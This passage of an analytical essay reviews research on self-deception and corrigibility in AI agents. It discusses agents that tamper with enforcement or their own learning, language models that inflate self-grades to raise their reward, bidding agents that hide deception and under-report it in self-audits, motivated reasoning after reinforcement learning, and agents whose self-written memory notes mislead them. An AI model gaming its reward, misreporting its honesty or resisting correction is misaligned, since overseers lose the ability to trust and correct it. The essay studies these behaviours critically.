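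An agent that is unsure is easier to correct. Suppose the bridge agent assigns a 1 in 19 chance that the bridge collapses on one crossing in ten, and an 18 in 19 chance that it collapses on one in two hundred. Its estimate of today's risk is still 0.01, and without further information it would value crossing every day at 9.27. If it can first ask an engineer who knows the answer, it expects to switch to the detour with probability 1/19, for a value of 8, and otherwise to cross every day, for a value of 9.52. Asking first is therefore worth 9.44, which is more than the 9.27 it expects without asking. The rule allows the agent to ask because its average belief afterwards is still 0.01.

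Everitt and colleagues describe a learner of this kind for goals, which treats what the user tells it as evidence about the intended reward function. In the grid, it goes straight to the user. It has a reason to make the evidence more informative but none to bias it. It might still do harm to get information, for example by interrogating the user by force. The designer also has to supply its assumptions about how evidence arises, and if those are wrong, the learner may dismiss a sound correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two approaches, so that the agent learns from evidence but ignores the possibility that someone will change the way it learns. The user could then replace a faulty learning process, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

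*The Veto Variable* (2026) draws a gloomier conclusion from the same work. It argues that if human enforcement stands between an agent and its goal, the agent has a "formally derived" incentive to modify the enforcement process. This goes further than the diagrams allow, since they can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that some designs remove the incentive to tamper with reward. Its warning applies much better to agents that consider tampering than to agents that ignore it.

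An agent can also become harder to correct without resisting anyone. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* points out that an agent that edits how it represents the world, or how it updates, may perform as well as before while later feedback affects it less and less. A designer who watched only its performance wouldn't notice that feedback was losing its effect.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives a precise condition for when self-modification preserves an agent's ability to learn. The agent keeps its guarantee of generalising from a finite amount of data, whatever process produced the data, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the hypotheses it could ever adopt, taken together. Capacity here means, roughly, how many different patterns the hypotheses can fit.

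Suppose that after every frost, the greenhouse robot is allowed to add a new hypothesis that frost comes on exactly the nights when it has come so far, and never again. Each new hypothesis fits the whole log. If the robot always adopts the latest one, it will expect no more frost, however many frosts it records. It has not permanently assigned zero probability to any outcome or erased anything from its log, but no finite number of frosts will make it light the heater.

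## What experiments with trained AI systems show

To demonstrate self-deception in a trained system, an experiment would have to show that the system changes its own record or estimate of the facts, that it later acts on the changed version, and that it makes the change because the new version makes success look more likely. If the greenhouse robot tells its owner the night is mild but still lights the heater, it is misleading only the owner. If it leaves the heater off because it misread a dirty thermometer, it has made an ordinary mistake. Motive is the hardest of the three to establish, because a wishful belief and an honest mistake can look identical. An experimenter can test for it by changing what the system stands to gain and checking whether the error shifts to match. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 each fail to show at least one of the three.

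### Grades that set their own reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In the "Honest" condition, it also graded itself, but its reward was the measured quality of the answer. In the "Control" condition, it was rewarded for measured quality and did not grade itself.

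On the summarization task, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, but measured quality was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Grade inflation (the average grade minus the average quality) reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where grades had no effect on reward. On the other two tasks, models in the Honest condition barely inflated their grades or graded themselves too low. The Selfgrade and Honest conditions used the same grading prompt, so the extra inflation must come from letting the grade control the reward.

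This doesn't show that the models came to think better of their summaries, because training rewarded high grades, and so made them more likely, whatever the model's own estimate of its work. The model gave the grade after it had finished the answer, and no later decision used it. This is much closer to forging a reward with a delusion box than to changing a belief. Africa and Ting's proof also compares a forged reward signal with a genuine one, as Ring and Orseau did for the reward-seeking agent, without considering the agent's opinion of its own work.

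The fall in quality also has a simple explanation. Each training update applied to the summary as well as the grade, so it reinforced whatever summary preceded a high grade. Some of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because the quality measure, ROUGE, counts overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary that uses different words can score badly.

A better test for a corrupted belief would have the model use the grade to make a decision, such as whether to revise a summary. If training on inflated grades made the model stop revising bad summaries, it would be acting on its own false assessment.

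### Agents that stopped recognising their own deception

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models bid against each other for contracts. Each bidder had a private profile of its true costs and abilities, and the client saw only what the bidders said. In one scenario, the client needs a website in 14 days, but a junior developer needs 21. After a session, the agent reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions. Ying and colleagues steered some agents towards honesty and some towards deception, and let others draw their own lessons. They compared the agents' assessments of their own honesty with those of a GPT-4o auditor that could see the private profiles.

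The unsteered agents and those steered towards honesty recognised all the deception the auditor found, a recall of 1.00. Among agents steered towards deception, recall fell to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.70 for Qwen3-Max. Precision stayed at 1.00, meaning the agents never labelled an honest statement as deceptive. All their mistakes were therefore in their own favour, as one would expect if they were deceiving themselves. Ying and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the models' safety training and the goal of winning.

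But an agent that knew the truth and hid it would produce the same figures. The steering text encouraged deceptive tactics and told the agents that ethics came second to victory, so an agent that followed it might well also lie about having deceived others. It might also have adopted a narrower definition of deception. One agent described its misleading statements as "bluffing", a normal part of bargaining. The published examples of such excuses don't settle the question, because they come from cases in which the agents admitted the deception.

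The sample was small, with three models and ten scenarios, each run three times. The auditor agreed well with human judges (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it may have done worse on the subtler claims that deception-guided agents make. The experiment also didn't test whether agents relied on their denials. An experimenter could test this by asking the junior developer to plan the work it had just promised. A plan that allowed 21 days would show that the agent was still acting on the truth.

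### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

Motivated reasoning is reasoning towards a conclusion chosen in advance, by playing up the points in its favour and playing down the rest. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, looked for it in Llama 3 8B after reinforcement learning in five settings. One setting rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and the others rewarded it for preferring risky options, safe options, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and training favoured the best over the worst. They then gave the trained model a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour, and had a larger model score its written reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated).

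In all five settings, the model followed the principles less as training went on, and its reasoning was scored as more motivated. In one case the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate payoff, arguing that it might not need the larger one in a year. The model seems to have adjusted an estimate of the facts to suit the choice that training had rewarded. This fits Mele's account of self-deception, in which a motive biases how someone treats the evidence. Models found reasons for whichever options they had been trained to prefer, safe or risky, so the bias depended on what training had rewarded and wasn't a general optimism.

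The experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning affects the choice. Training may have given the model a habit of choosing the immediate payoff, and the model may then write reasoning to fit that choice. The main prompt made this more likely by asking for the model's preferred answer before it worked through the principles. Motivated reasoning usually still increased with a stricter prompt that left out this step, though less smoothly. One could test whether the reasoning matters by replacing the convenient estimate with an accurate one halfway through and seeing whether the choice changed.

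The scores seem fairly reliable. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples, and 46 of the ratings were within one point of the scoring model's. But Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, on a single small model, so they report no error bars.

### Memory files that mislead their authors

An agent that consults its own notes can change them and then act on the change. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that grade their own work, store it with the grade, and look it up when a similar task arrives. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 per cent of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41 per cent, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini marked 54 per cent.

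They then gave an agent the 1,534 questions of BIRD, a benchmark in which it has to write database queries. For each question, the agent saw its four most similar past attempts and their grades. Let p be the share of trusted attempts that are in fact wrong. The agent's error rate was roughly

e = 0.32 + 0.38p

It marked 76 per cent of its wrong queries and 90 per cent of its right ones as correct, so the share of wrong attempts among newly trusted ones is

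p′ = 0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e))

If past attempts had no influence, e would stay at 0.32 and p would settle at 0.28. With that influence, p settles at 0.45, close to the measured 0.42. The agent's overgenerous grades therefore led to new errors, many of which it also marked as correct. Memory still raised accuracy slightly, from 52.4 to 54.0 per cent. Accuracy rose further to 56.9 per cent when automatic checks, such as whether a query ran and returned anything, marked suspicious entries as untrusted.

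This agent grades its own answers too generously and relies on those grades, but nothing rewards it for this. A simpler explanation is that it misses its mistakes because it lacks the same knowledge it needed to answer correctly. Outside judges with no incentive to inflate the grades also did poorly. When three models from the GPT-5.4 family regraded Haiku's answers and all agreed, they were right only 21 per cent of the time. A check that looked up external evidence was far more accurate.

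In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) found that unlucky failures distorted agents' notes more than lucky successes did, the opposite of what would be expected if agents distorted their notes out of hope. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two tools. One tool had succeeded in 80 to 93 per cent of past runs and the other in 50 to 70 per cent. A model read an account of one previous run and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, along with the full record of both tools, and chose which tool to use.

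After the better tool had failed by chance, models chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time with the lesson in memory and 0.4 per cent of the time with an irrelevant note instead. After the worse tool had succeeded by luck, they chose it 0.4 per cent of the time with the lesson and 0.3 per cent with the irrelevant note. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39 per cent of the time after the better tool had failed, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

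The wording of the task explains much of this. After a failure, the instructions called for recovery procedures, which gave the models a reason to recommend a change. The rate fell to 3.1 per cent when Nakayashiki used one instruction for both outcomes and let the model write that nothing needed to change. Some of the switching may also have been sensible, since a recent failure can indicate a fault. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points when the record left that possibility open and about 4 points when it included a statement that failures were independent.

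Pessimistic notes in an agent's memory can persist. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left 13 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. One agent wrote in its memory file that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent built taller towers after the researchers erased the note. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent's requests to a service time out, so it records that the service has failed and avoids it in later sessions. An agent that acts on an optimistic note soon finds out whether it is true, but an agent that avoids a tool gets no evidence that the tool works.

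Another agent on the island celebrated a "50-cycle juggling marathon" as a record, but later worked out that the catches had been too quick to be real. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. It had no reward to lose by doing this, so the episode doesn't show what an agent would do if it had something to lose by being honest.

### Written beliefs and fixed predictions

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) warns that a faulty rule in an agent's memory can shape its later runs, and that the agent may then infer the same rule again from those runs. The paper proposes keeping the records of the runs and discarding the rules after use. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rules but makes it harder for the agent to revise them to suit itself. In this system, a coding agent repeatedly edits the program around a fixed language model to raise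 its score on a set of tasks. The agent also maintains a document of beliefs about which edits work. Each belief has a confidence between 0 and 1, the evidence for and against it, and a status of hypothesis, confirmed or refuted.

Before testing an edit, the agent writes down which belief it is relying on, which group of tasks should improve and by how much, and what result would prove the belief wrong. After the test, it compares this prediction with the raw results and revises only the beliefs those results bear on. It also adds an entry to a history that it isn't allowed to rewrite. This prevents the agent from claiming afterwards that it predicted whatever happened, and it keeps refuted beliefs on record.

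On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research, the agent predicted that answering from a summary of the evidence would raise the score on long tasks by at least 0.10. The summary fixed five tasks but broke four others. An agent with no written prediction could have remembered only the five fixes. This agent restricted the summary to cases in which the program had no usable answer, and the overall pass rate rose from 0.450 to 0.575. On another benchmark, the score changed after an edit, but the logs contained no evidence that the new code had run, so the agent did not change the belief that had led to the edit.

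The predictions still looked hopeful: in two runs of 30 rounds each, the agent predicted a net improvement all 60 times, although most types of question did not improve in a typical round. Chen and colleagues point out that the instructions ask for an improvement in every round, so the agent has to predict one. This requirement is enough to explain the predictions without wishful thinking.

The document seems to contain real information. Chen and colleagues asked a separate model to predict which types of question would improve after an edit. Its predictions were correct for 54 per cent of the types it named when it had the document, 46 per cent when it had a copy with false contents, and 44 per cent when it had neither. The full system also beat a version without the document on unseen tasks in all five benchmarks, by between 0.02 and 0.15. It is less clear that the rules for revising beliefs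 caused the improvement. In a smaller comparison, the full system scored 0.47 on average and an agent that kept free-form notes scored 0.43, but scores varied by more than this difference between runs of the same system.

The agent also grades its own predictions, which gives it some leeway in judging them. In its second GAIA prediction, it estimated that there were about 10 to 15 long tasks, but when it graded the result, it estimated about 15 to 20 for the same group. The difference probably didn't matter here, because five more tasks passed and none got worse. But an agent with a motive could change which tasks it counts in the group to make a failed prediction look correct. It could also ignore the rule against rewriting the history, since that rule is only an instruction to the same agent that edits the document. To hold such an agent to its predictions, a designer would have to make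 it list the tasks by name in advance and store the list where the agent can't change it.
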